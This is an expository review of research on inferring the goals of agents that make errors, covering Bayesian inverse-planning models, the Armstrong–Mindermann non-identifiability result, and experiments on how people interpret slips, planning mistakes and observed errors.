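Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an observer model that allows for false beliefs and one kind of faulty planning, caused by hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. Such an agent may prefer \$110 after 31 days to \$100 after 30 days, but take the \$100 when the thirtieth day comes. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change of mind when it plans, while a "sophisticated" agent does and avoids temptation if it can.

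The observer describes an agent by its beliefs, how much it values each outcome, its $k$, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated) and how random its choices are under the Boltzmann rule. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination.

In one of the grid worlds, an agent called Alice sets out along the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but turns off on the way and eats at a donut store, D2. An identical store, D1, is nearer to her starting point. Her path is a poor one whether she wanted the cafe or a donut. There are at least four ways to explain it:

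- She planned badly. She wanted the cafe and did not foresee that she would give in to temptation when she came near D2.
- She had a false belief. She wanted a donut and did not know that D1 was open.
- She had a different preference. She likes the donuts at D2 better, if the stores are not identical after all.
- Her choices are very noisy.

Some invented numbers show how the first explanation works. Let $k = 1$, and let a donut be worth 5 to Alice and a meal at the cafe 10. She starts four steps from D1, five from D2 and eight from the cafe. At the start, D1 is worth 5/5 = 1.00, D2 5/6 = 0.83 and the cafe 10/9 = 1.11, so she heads for the cafe. Four steps later she is one step from D2 and four from the cafe. The donut is now worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the cafe 10/5 = 2.0, so she turns off to D2.

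This happens only if the cafe is worth between 9 and 12.5. Below that range she would have gone to D1 at once, and above it she would have walked past D2. Evans and colleagues point out that because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of values, it is a less probable explanation than a simple preference for D2 when the observer knows nothing else about Alice.

People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the agent. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or a longer route to the cafe that avoids D2. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen it go to the cafe twice. Of four explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for the long route. In another experiment, the participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's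 path and 40 for the long route. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Several explanations of the long route were that the agent may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on the way was closed. The observer model's three leading explanations for each path were the same as the participants'.

The last experiment tested whether people would infer a preference that went against the agent's most frequent choice. Fifty people saw an agent choose the donut chain twice and the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the participants judged that it did. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, but for 50 people with one answer each that is about one standard error, so the interval should be twice as wide. The result is therefore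 compatible with an even split. But if people had simply counted visits, we would expect far fewer to have chosen the cafe.

### Wrong beliefs about what an action does

Alice may have been wrong about which shops were open. People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions, as when a driver brakes on ice and skids. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. Their model keeps the Boltzmann rule but calculates the value of each action from the effects that the person expects:

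$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{believed}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$T_{\text{believed}}$ is the person's belief about which situation $s'$ will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$. $R$ is the reward for that step, $V(s')$ is the value of being in the new situation, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. A person who acts well given a false belief can do badly in the real world, even with no noise in their choices.

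Suppose the person in the corridor with a goal at each end now drives a cart with a lever. There is a 10 per cent chance that they mistakenly believe pushing the lever right moves the cart left, and vice versa. Assume also that they never learn from watching the cart. With both goals equally probable beforehand and $\beta = 1$, one push to the right lowers the probability of the left-hand goal to 0.20. Further pushes to the right bring it closer to 0.10 but never below, because someone who wants to go left and has the lever backwards is as likely to push right as someone who wants to go right and understands the lever. If the chance of a reversed belief were 50 per cent, the probability of the left-hand goal would stay at 0.50 however long the observer watched.

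The observer can resolve this ambiguity by first watching the person drive to an end they are known to want. A few pushes will show whether they have the lever backwards, and the observer can use that knowledge when the goal is unknown. Reddy and colleagues do the same on a larger scale, estimating a person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards and then using those beliefs to infer what the person intends in new tasks. They tested this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's true physics did. The program could then infer where a player was trying to go and choose the control input that would actually take the craft there.

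A single known task may not be enough. If the observer has only seen the person drive left, the person may believe that the lever works normally, or that pushing it either way moves the cart left. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and in some experiments they also assume that the person expects only results that some real action could produce. Their method can in principle work when all the rewards are unknown, but they report that this usually makes the beliefs too difficult to learn.

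### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

The reversed lever is a special case of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill and errors. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

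Two such pairs can explain why the woman walks to the shed. In the first, a step towards the shed is worth 1 to her and any other step is worth 0, and she always takes the most valuable step. In the second, a step towards the shed is worth −1 and any other step is worth 0, and she always takes the least valuable step. She walks to the shed in both cases, even though she wants to get there in the first and to avoid it in the second.

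The same trick works for any planner. Define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so that it does what the original planner would do for the opposite wants. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the reversed planner with the reversed wants produces exactly the same behaviour as the original pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem goes further, showing that every reward function is compatible with every policy. This is because, for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. Watching for longer would not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation. A helper who knew only the behaviour also could not rule out wants that would make its help at least half as bad as the worst possible help.

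Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the planner that ignores wants contains little more than that, so it is simpler still. A realistic account of a person has to add details, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

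If the programming language can express a reversal briefly, it follows that the reversed pair is equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account is more complex. They defend this by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of inferring what people want from their behaviour.

The result exposes an assumption in the mixture likelihood, where the observer averages over kinds of error. With planners in place of errors, the average is

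$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$. The 10 per cent chance that the woman had neglected the key was a number of this kind. Her behaviour alone could not have provided it.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that they go beyond a preference for simplicity and that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. An observer who considers only slips, lapses and short-sighted plans is already making assumptions of this kind.

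Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, set out three assumptions that an inference program could use. One is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out a person who always chooses their worst option, but the observer still doesn't know which errors a person makes. They imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who blamed the delay on a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

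Another assumption, which Reddy and colleagues make, is that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. This knowledge is useful only if the person plans the same way in the other tasks, which is the third assumption. Shah and colleagues call the third assumption strong, since people probably have different habits of thought for different tasks.

Seeing the person in varied situations also helps, up to a point. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it in every possible environment reveals its reward function, apart from differences of scale that do not affect its choices. But if its planner is unknown, the reversed pair fits every new situation as well as the original does. Variety still helps in choosing among ordinary explanations. Suppose someone points out D1 to Alice, and the next day she again goes into D2 when she passes it on the way to the cafe. Ignorance of D1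 is no longer a good explanation, though temptation and a preference for D2 still are. If she then goes to D2 on a day when the cafe is closed and D1 is nearer, a preference for D2 becomes the better explanation.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn how an agent plans from data, without being told which biases to expect. They simulated an optimal agent and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise, for 12 kinds in total. The agents moved around random grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. A neural network learned to imitate the agents' planning, and the program then searched for the rewards that would make the network act as the agent had. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by using them to plan a route and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward that route collected.

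| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent follows the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| Planner learned, with rewards known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Planner learned, no rewards known, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Planner learned, no rewards known, no such starting point | 3% |

The drop from 86 to 3 per cent is consistent with the impossibility result. When no rewards were known, the program inferred useful rewards only if it started by assuming that the agents were competent.

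For an optimal agent without noise, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score from 87 to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it. Their full results are more mixed. The exact algorithm did better than learning with known rewards for every agent without noise, but it scored only 9 per cent for an otherwise optimal agent with Boltzmann noise and averaged 72 per cent over all 12 agents. The study tested no people, and its neural planners dated from 2019.

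### An agent that is still learning

All of these methods assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone new to a task makes errors that later disappear. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from watching such a person. The learner sees the reward for each action, and the observer sees only the actions.

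They first assume only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's regret.

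The observer can't count on learning anything else. Suppose two viewers each choose a thriller every night. One loves thrillers and dislikes all other films, while the other likes every kind of film equally. Neither has any regret. Whatever values the observer assigns to the other films, the error for at least one viewer never shrinks, however many nights the observer watches.

The second assumption is that the learner follows the Boltzmann model with estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The less popular choices then carry information. If $p(a)$ is the share of times that the learner has chosen action $a$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, the observer estimates

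$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\right)$$

with the rewards scaled to add up to zero. A viewer who picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent would have rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 at $\beta = 1$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks over time if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough, although the guarantee is weak for actions that the learner rarely takes. They extend the result to tasks with many situations. They only conjecture that an observer could also come to match the learner's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee.

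This inference depends heavily on the Boltzmann assumption. The observer has to know $\beta$, because doubling it would halve every inferred reward in the example. The formula also treats any lasting pattern of choice as a preference, so a viewer who kept choosing westerns out of habit would seem to like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since it must eventually estimate every reward perfectly.

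### Plans the observer has not thought of

To judge a plan faulty, an observer must compare it with better plans, which the observer may not know. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, describe a robot whose goal is to go through either an orange door or a green one. It must first collect three parts to make a key of the right colour. In one layout, it collects them along a route that would be needlessly long if its goal were the orange door. A full inverse-planning model considers every plan and identifies the green door as the goal. Nakahashi and Yamada expect that people will often answer orange, because the shorter route to the orange door is hard to spot.

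Their model changes one term. In full inverse planning, the likelihood of a goal $g$ is a sum over all plans $p$ that would achieve it:

$$P(\mathbf{a} \mid g) \propto \sum_p P(\mathbf{a} \mid p)\, P(p \mid g)$$

Nakahashi and Yamada replace $P(\mathbf{a} \mid p)$, the probability of the actions under the plan, with $P(p \mid \mathbf{a})$, a measure of how easily an observer could predict the plan from the actions. Plans that are hard to predict then get little weight, even if they are good.

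To test this, Nakahashi and Yamada showed 47 adults in Japan part of the path of an agent that was collecting pieces to build an item. In each of nine tasks, participants rated how likely the agent was to be building each of four items. The new model's probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning matched people less well when the agent had more kinds of piece left to collect, which left more possible plans to consider. It fit a few participants better than the new model did, so some people apparently looked further ahead. Nakahashi and Yamada chose the tasks so that the two models would disagree, so the results do not show how often people overlook plans in everyday life.

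The overlooked plan in the doors example makes a poor route look sensible, but the same limitation can also make a sensible route look like an error. A passenger who does not know that the direct road to the fish store is closed may mistake the driver's detour for a habit slip. The experiment did not test this, since nobody asked the participants whether the agent had made an error.

An observer can guard against overlooked plans and goals by reserving some probability for explanations not yet considered. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) treats the observer who never forms a new hypothesis, however unexpected the behaviour, as a special case. But the reserve helps only if the behaviour seems unexpected. Suppose the man at the fence has not thought of the rake. He gives a 5 per cent chance to "something else", under which each of the four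 moves is equally probable, and divides the rest equally between the lawnmower and the bench. The woman takes three steps east. If he allows only for slips, the probability of "something else" rises above 99 per cent, and he has good reason to look for another goal. If he also allows a 10 per cent chance that she neglected the key, the probability is only 2 per cent, because a lapse or a planning mistake explains her steps well enough.

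## Experiments in which people infer the goal of an agent that errs

The same behaviour can fit more than one goal, but people who watch it often agree on one. In 2021, Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people's judgements remain reliable when the agent sometimes makes mistakes. They showed people short animations of an agent and paused the animations to ask what the agent wanted. They then compared the answers with the predictions of three kinds of observer model: their full model, lesioned models (the full model with one kind of error removed) and the Boltzmann model.

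### Doors, Keys and Gems

In the first task, the agent moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up, so an agent that wastes a key can permanently lose access to a gem. At each pause, viewers picked the gem they thought the agent most likely wanted, or several gems if those seemed equally likely. Alanqary and colleagues divided each viewer's answer equally among the gems picked, then averaged across viewers.

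They designed 16 animations in four groups:

- The agent takes the best route.
- The agent uses up the keys it can reach and locks its gem away.
- The agent sets off without a key it needs and has to go back for it.
- The agent takes a few false steps and then corrects itself.

Twenty adults in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The analysis excluded two who failed comprehension questions or scored too few points. The remaining 18 each saw every animation. The full model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with their average answers. In this task, the full model covers only limited planning and slips, because the name of a gem is hard to garble.

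In the most telling animation, the agent wastes its only key on the first of the two doors to the red gem. Viewers concluded at that moment that the agent wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never reach it.

A simple calculation shows why the full model agrees with them. With the best-fitting settings, about three plans in ten come from a search of fewer than ten states. Suppose, then, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of agents that want the red gem would open the door too early, while only 2 per cent of those that want another gem would open it by accident. If all three gems were equally probable beforehand, seeing the agent open the door early raises the probability that it wants the red gem to 88 per cent.

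The Boltzmann model instead shifts towards the yellow gem as the inferred goal, because its agent would know the consequences of wasting the key. An agent that wanted the yellow gem would lose only a few steps by wasting it, and with the noise setting that fitted people best, an action that wastes two steps is still 78 per cent as probable as the best action.

### Block Words

In the second task, the agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom. Viewers knew the word was one of five, and they answered each time the agent had picked up a block and put it down. There were again 16 animations in four groups. In one group the agent made no errors. In the others it built a misspelling, covered a block it would need later, or made a slip such as dropping a block in the wrong place. Each person saw ten of the animations. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 32 people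 and analysed the answers of 27. The full model correlated with their average answers at 0.86.

In one animation, the agent is trying to spell "pear" in a tower of letters that reads from top to bottom. It should put the a on the r, then add the e and the p. Instead it puts the e on the r, then adds the a and the p, so the tower reads "paer". People and the full model treat this as a misspelling of "pear", whereas the Boltzmann model favours "reap".

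Counting moves helps to explain that odd choice. Taking the blocks off the tower one at a time and stacking them again reverses their order, and "paer" backwards is "reap", so the agent could get from "paer" to "reap" in four moves. Getting to "pear" would take six, because the p, the a and the e all have to come off and go back on. The Boltzmann model measures how far each action brings the agent towards a goal, and by that measure the agent has been making better progress towards "reap". The model cannot represent that "paer" looks like "pear".

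An earlier workshop version of the paper describes a similar case, in which the agent wants "cower" but builds "cwoer". People settled on "cower" once all five letters were in the tower, and they stayed confident while the agent corrected the order. The Boltzmann model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the last block went on. The tie again comes from the moves required. Once the o is in the w's place, the agent has to remove the o and everything above it to spell either word. Putting the c on top is then equally pointless for both words, so a Boltzmann observer learns nothing from it, whereas a person recognises the intended word from it.

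The Boltzmann model is also unlikely to describe how anyone could think about this task, because it assumes that the agent knows the value of each of the roughly 400,000 possible arrangements of eight blocks. To run the model, Alanqary and colleagues had to limit the computation to arrangements that appeared in the animations.

### Removing one kind of error at a time

One lesioned model omits goal confusion from the full model, another omits limited planning, and a third omits slips. If a lesioned model matches people's goal judgements less well than the full model does on a certain kind of animation, those judgements probably depend on something like the missing part.

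| Task | What goes wrong | Models closest to people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Planning: the gem is lost for good | Full model |
| Maze | Planning: the agent has to go back for a key | Full model |
| Maze | Action: a few false steps | Boltzmann model and the model without limited planning, slightly ahead of the full model |
| Words | Goal: a misspelling | Full model |
| Words | Planning: a needed block gets covered | Other models slightly ahead of the full model |
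| Words | Action: a block dropped or the wrong one picked up | Other models slightly ahead of the full model |

The result is clearer in the maze. The models that allow only for mistaken actions did much worse when the plan was mistaken, and the model that doesn't allow for mistaken actions did badly when the action was mistaken. A single general allowance for error would not produce this pattern. When viewers judge a goal, they seem to treat a planning mistake, such as wasting a key, differently from a mistaken action.

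The word task supports this less well. The model without slips did worst on every kind of animation, and the model without goal confusion did poorly on misspellings. But the Boltzmann model did well on planning mistakes, and Alanqary and colleagues suspect this was because the mistakes were so brief. If they are right, the word task hardly tested whether people recognise a faulty plan.

The full model's lead over the lesioned models across all the animations is weaker evidence than it looks. With the slip rate or the rate of goal confusion set close to zero, the full model is nearly the same as a lesioned one, so after fitting, it should rarely do worse overall. Alanqary and colleagues chose the settings that best matched people's answers and then reported how well the model matched those same answers. A stricter test would have kept those settings fixed and used new animations.

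In the workshop version, the researchers fitted the settings separately for each animation, assuming that an observer adjusts to the individual and expects more slips from someone careless. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.89. In the final version, they used the same settings throughout each task, and the correlations fell only to 0.87 and 0.86. The good match therefore did not depend on tuning the model to every animation.

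### How much the correlations show

The samples were small. In the maze task, 18 people answered each question, so an average near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 12 points. The word task had more people, but each saw only ten animations, so each animation had about 17 viewers and the standard error is about the same. If the four groups of animations were equal in size, each comparison for one kind of error uses four animations, and a single animation could easily produce a "slight" lead for one model over another.

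The averages also don't show how uncertain individual viewers were. Viewers could select more than one goal only if the goals seemed equally likely, and they earned points in proportion to the probability they gave the true goal. Someone who thought the red gem 60 per cent likely and the yellow gem 40 per cent likely would do best to pick red alone. If all 18 viewers thought this, the average would be 100 per cent for red, so an average of 60 per cent probably means that the viewers disagreed. The model's probabilities, which describe one observer's uncertainty, were therefore compared with averages that are closer to vote counts.

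Correlation can overstate how well a model matches people's judgements. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, avoid Pearson's correlation, the usual measure in this field, because it treats two sets of probabilities as similar merely for having many zeros in common. Suppose people give two of five words probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent and the other three zero, while a model gives the same two words 30 and 70 per cent. The correlation is 0.58, even though the model favours the wrong word. A high correlation may therefore partly reflect agreement on words that nobody would consider.

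Another problem is that Alanqary and colleagues removed people who scored below a threshold. This is a sensible way to exclude random clicking, which paying for accuracy also discourages. But the points measured how well people found the agent's true goal, so the rule may also have removed some who tried and were misled by the errors. This can explain only a little of the result, because only 2 people were dropped from the maze task and 5 from the word task, including those who failed the comprehension questions.

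This means that 0.87 and 0.86 do not measure how well people in general cope with errors. It does not undermine the finding about the red gem, where people's inferences and the Boltzmann model's moved in opposite directions.

The list of goals, which the man at the fence doesn't have, also made the task easier. A viewer who knows that the five words include "pear" but not "paer" can tell at once that the tower is wrong.

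### Inferring the goal, noticing the error and naming it

Working out an agent's goal despite an error, noticing the error and identifying its kind are different abilities. If a man walks into a room, stops, looks round and walks out again, anyone can see that he has forgotten something, but not what he came for. A viewer of the maze could find the goal by a simple rule, such as that an agent wants the gem whose door it opens, without realising that the agent needed two more keys. Similarly, a reader could find the word intended by "paer" by choosing the listed word with the most letters in the right places.

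The goal judgements measure only the first ability. Alanqary and colleagues present their findings as support for the idea that people distinguish between mistakes in goals, plans and actions. The appendix to their final paper gives some figures on the other two abilities. People usually detected the agent's mistakes, at rates of 81 and 70 per cent, but they correctly identified action mistakes only 20 per cent of the time.

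The detection rates are encouraging, but they mean little without the rate of false alarms, because a viewer who called every path mistaken would detect every mistake. The 20 per cent is more of a problem for the claim that people tell the types apart. Random guessing between two or three types would do better, so if the viewers had such a choice, most of them must have favoured some other answer.

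People who called these action mistakes planning mistakes may have had good reason. In the maze animations with action mistakes, the agent takes "a few false steps" before it corrects itself. It might, for example, take two steps in the same wrong direction and then turn back. At the fitted slip rate of 0.05, with three wrong moves to choose from, the probability of two slips in that direction is about 0.0003. If the right sort of planning mistake happens only once in a hundred times, the probability of such a mistake followed by two steps as planned is about 0.009, or 32 times as high. An observer whose inferences matched the full model's would therefore call this a planning mistake and be marked wrong.

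The answer was counted as wrong because it did not match the researchers' label for the animation. The animated agent has no intentions that could show which was right. Alanqary and colleagues acknowledge that a path may have more than one interpretation, and say they designed the animations to make some mistakes more likely than others. People may therefore have scored low because they could not recognise a slip or because the animations did not look much like slips. The second explanation is less convincing for the word task, where a slip may be a single block dropped in the wrong place.

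The lesion results are still compatible with the 20 per cent figure, because an observer can be sure of the goal without knowing which error occurred, as in the example of the man at the fence. People may take account of how plans fail when they judge goals, even if they cannot say, when asked, that a plan has failed.

### Later experiments

No one seems to have replicated either experiment as of October 2026, and no later goal-inference experiment seems to vary the kind of error or ask people to name it. Several later studies use the same or closely related tasks, but their agents behave sensibly.

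The 2024 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Block Words again, but without giving viewers a list of words to choose from. Viewers typed their own guesses, which could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. There were between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks. The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, and 50 of them saw each of the 16 animations.

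The researchers wanted to know how people come up with guesses about an agent's goal. Their model completes the letters already stacked, the way a phone completes a word, and then drops the guesses that would make the agent's actions irrational. If the agent puts an i on an n that already sits on a k, the model proposes "pink". If the agent then puts a t on the p, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent has covered the letter it would need next.

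This helps show whether people think about the agent's plan at all or just look for the word that most resembles the tower, which the 2021 experiments left open. In the animations where completing the letters gave misleading guesses, people did considerably better than a model that only completed letters. When the agent in one of these animations put an m on an f, viewers became less inclined to guess "make" or "fake" and more inclined to guess "take", which resemblance alone would not have led them to do.

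It also shows people treating a wasteful move as evidence against a goal, whereas viewers in the red gem experiment treated one as an error in pursuing the goal. Both responses can be right. Covering the p is a poor move for someone who wants "pink", but it is probably a good move for at least one of the hundreds of other possible words. The maze had only two other gems, and using up the key on that door was not a good way to get either. An observer who allows for errors should attribute a move to error only when no other goal explains it better. Nobody has yet tested when people infer an error rather than a different goal by showing them the same wrong move with a short and a long list of possible goals.

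The model that combined both steps matched people best, but the differences were modest. The similarity score was the overlap between two sets of probabilities divided by their combined extent, so a perfect match scores 1. The example with the wrong favourite among five words scores 0.43. The combined model scored about 0.35, a model that weighed every possible word 0.31, and the model that only completed letters between 0.30 and 0.32. One half of the participants matched the other half at only 0.44, so people disagreed a good deal among themselves, which made them harder for any model to match.

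In this study, the researchers tried two ways for the simulated agent to search for a plan. A*, which the 2021 model used to produce planning mistakes, fitted people's inferences slightly worse than a simpler search. The researchers take this as a hint that people may not picture another person's search for a plan in detail, at least when many goals are possible. The animations showed no faulty planning, so the finding does not contradict the 2021 result, but it casts doubt on the idea that people imagine noisy A* searches when they watch someone plan badly.

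The researchers excluded 139 of 800 responses because the participant had added guesses and never removed any, which they took as a failure to follow the instructions. They were most probably right, but a viewer who thought that the agent might have covered the p by mistake would have had a reason to keep "pink" on the list, and the exclusion would have removed that viewer's answers too.

In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave their 200 participants even less information. Participants saw a single picture of an agent in a maze with gems, or of a half-built tower that someone had abandoned because of a fire alarm, and judged what the agent wanted or which blocks it had touched. The model's predictions, which assume a Boltzmann agent, correlated strongly with people's answers. A still picture doesn't show the order of the actions, so it would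 be hard to tell whether an agent had slipped, planned badly or done neither.

The researchers left out maze positions where an agent holding the key it needed had no reason to be, such as a far corner away from the doors, because asking about them repeatedly confused participants about how the task worked. An error would have explained why the agent was there. The confusion suggests that people can also respond to behaviour that makes no sense by doubting that they have understood the situation. None of the 2021 models includes an observer who is unsure of the rules.

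*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies. Sixty people looked at photographs of five blocks and a pair of hands taking hold of one or two of them. In some trials they judged which of two final arrangements the person was trying to build, and in others which of two first actions would lead to a given arrangement. The paper's model simulates the body and gravity, so it can predict, for instance, that pulling out one block will let others drop into place. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.88 across both kinds of trial.

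This model does include a small error in where a hand puts a block down. The researchers limited the error to 0.01 units in each direction to prevent releases that would make the blocks artificially unstable. The blocks are 0.05 units wide, and a block counts as correctly placed if its centre is within 0.018 units of the target. The largest possible error across all three directions combined is just over 0.017 units, so an unsteady hand alone cannot make a placement count as a failure. The photographs, as described, show no failures either.

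A model can correlate highly with people's goal judgements in experiments where nobody errs. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a model that treats agents as rational planners reached a correlation of 0.93. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore informative about how people treat errors only when compared with those of models that leave errors out, on animations that contain them. Gjata and colleagues (2022) asked whether adults and children consider what would happen if someone's action failed, as when a person skips along the edge of a cliff. This involves judging an error that might happen, and doesn't require the observer to explain one that has happened.

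None of these experiments includes a memory lapse. The closest case is the agent in the maze that sets off without a key and has to go back, but its path would look the same whether it forgot the key or never planned to fetch it. An experiment could separate the two by changing what the agent does before it walks to the door. In one version, it would pick up the key, put it down to do something else, and leave without it. In the other, it would never go near the key. Viewers could then say what the agent wants, whether anything has gone wrong and, in their own words, why, as participants did when Evans and colleagues asked about Alice's detour. If people recognise lapses, they should mention forgetting far more often in the first version, even if they name the same goal in both.

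## Experiments on how people respond to another person's error

The viewers in the 2021 experiments usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but they rarely recognized a mistaken action as a mistake. They may still react differently to different kinds of error, even if they cannot name them. Several experiments could reveal this because they measure people's reactions without asking them to guess a goal. These reactions include changes in brain activity, decisions to retaliate and feelings of mattering less to someone. In all the brain studies, errors are also unexpected because people usually do things right, so a response to an error may only be surprise.

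### Wrong notes

When people make an error, electrodes on the scalp record a brief dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head. A similar dip occurs when they see someone else make an error. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023), in *Slip or fallacy?*, tested whether the dip grows with the size of the error. They had 21 pianists play pieces that required large hand movements on a muted keyboard. In a small error, the pianist pressed a key one white key away from the right one, and in a large error, two keys away. Another 23 pianists learned one of the pieces by heart, watched silent videos of the first group's hands and counted the errors.

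| Key pressed | Average dip in players (microvolts) | Average dip in observers (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| One key off | 1.87 | 1.19 |
| Two keys off | 3.16 | 1.35 |

The players' response grew with the size of the error, but the observers' response did not differ significantly between large and small errors. The observers also missed many errors and usually counted too few, which would have diluted any difference. A follow-up analysis found that the observers could have been responding to how rare the errors were, rather than to the fact that they were errors. At best, then, the study distinguishes responses to unexpected acts from responses to expected ones.

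Despite its title, the study compares errors by size rather than kind. It mixes slips with errors by players who had probably learned a note wrongly and pressed the wrong key on purpose. When the researchers analysed the players' own responses, they left out notes that were correct less than 40 per cent of the time, to exclude these systematic errors. They kept the notes when analysing the responses of the observers, who knew the piece and had no reason to expect the wrong key. The researchers did not compare how observers responded to slips and to wrongly learned notes, although only the latter come from a false belief about the piece.

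The observers rated a player as less experienced the more errors they had counted. This suggests that people use errors to estimate how error-prone someone is, which an observer needs to know to interpret the next odd action. The player's actual experience had no significant effect on the ratings, but with only nine different videos, this does not show that errors are a poor guide to experience in general.

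In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020) tried to separate surprise from error. They analysed data from 33 people who watched a simulated player follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells and then point to a shell. In half of the trials, the ball switched shells in a way that supposedly only the observers could see. The player should then choose the wrong shell, because he believes the ball is under it. If he chooses the right one, he has made an error from his own point of view. A brain response to this choice could reflect either surprise or an understanding that he has erred.

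To separate the observers' surprise from their response to the player's error, the researchers made the shells move more than three times as fast in half of the trials. They reasoned that the observers would expect more guessing and be less surprised by either choice, but that the same choice would still count as an error for the player. The observers did expect fewer correct choices from a tricked player, so they took his false belief into account. The brain response that the researchers had planned to analyse did not follow these expectations, but an earlier one, about 160 milliseconds after the choice, was smaller when the observer had expected the choice more strongly. This suggests that the earlier response reflects surprise, but the researchers decided to analyse it after looking at the data, so the finding needs to be tested in a new experiment.

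### Wrong loops, wrong objects and wrong grips

In *Early modulation of intra-cortical inhibition during the observation of action mistakes*, Cardellicchio, Hilt and colleagues (2018) showed 19 people sequences of photographs of someone tying a knot. In one third of the sequences, the actor tied the knot correctly. In another third, the actor passed the end of the rope through the loop from above instead of below, so the knot came undone. In the rest, the rope suddenly appeared cut in two, so the knot could not be tied, through no fault of the actor. The two kinds of failure were equally common, so rarity cannot explain a difference in how people responded to them.

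While people watched, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the brain area that controls hand movements. Each pulse makes a hand muscle twitch. A weaker pulse 3 milliseconds beforehand normally makes the twitch smaller, and the size of this reduction indicates the strength of inhibition in the motor cortex. They tested this 120, 180 and 240 milliseconds after the picture of the failure appeared. At 120 milliseconds, inhibition was weaker for the wrong loop than for the correct knot or the cut rope. The cut rope had a similar effect only at 240 milliseconds. Twitches after a single pulse did not differ.

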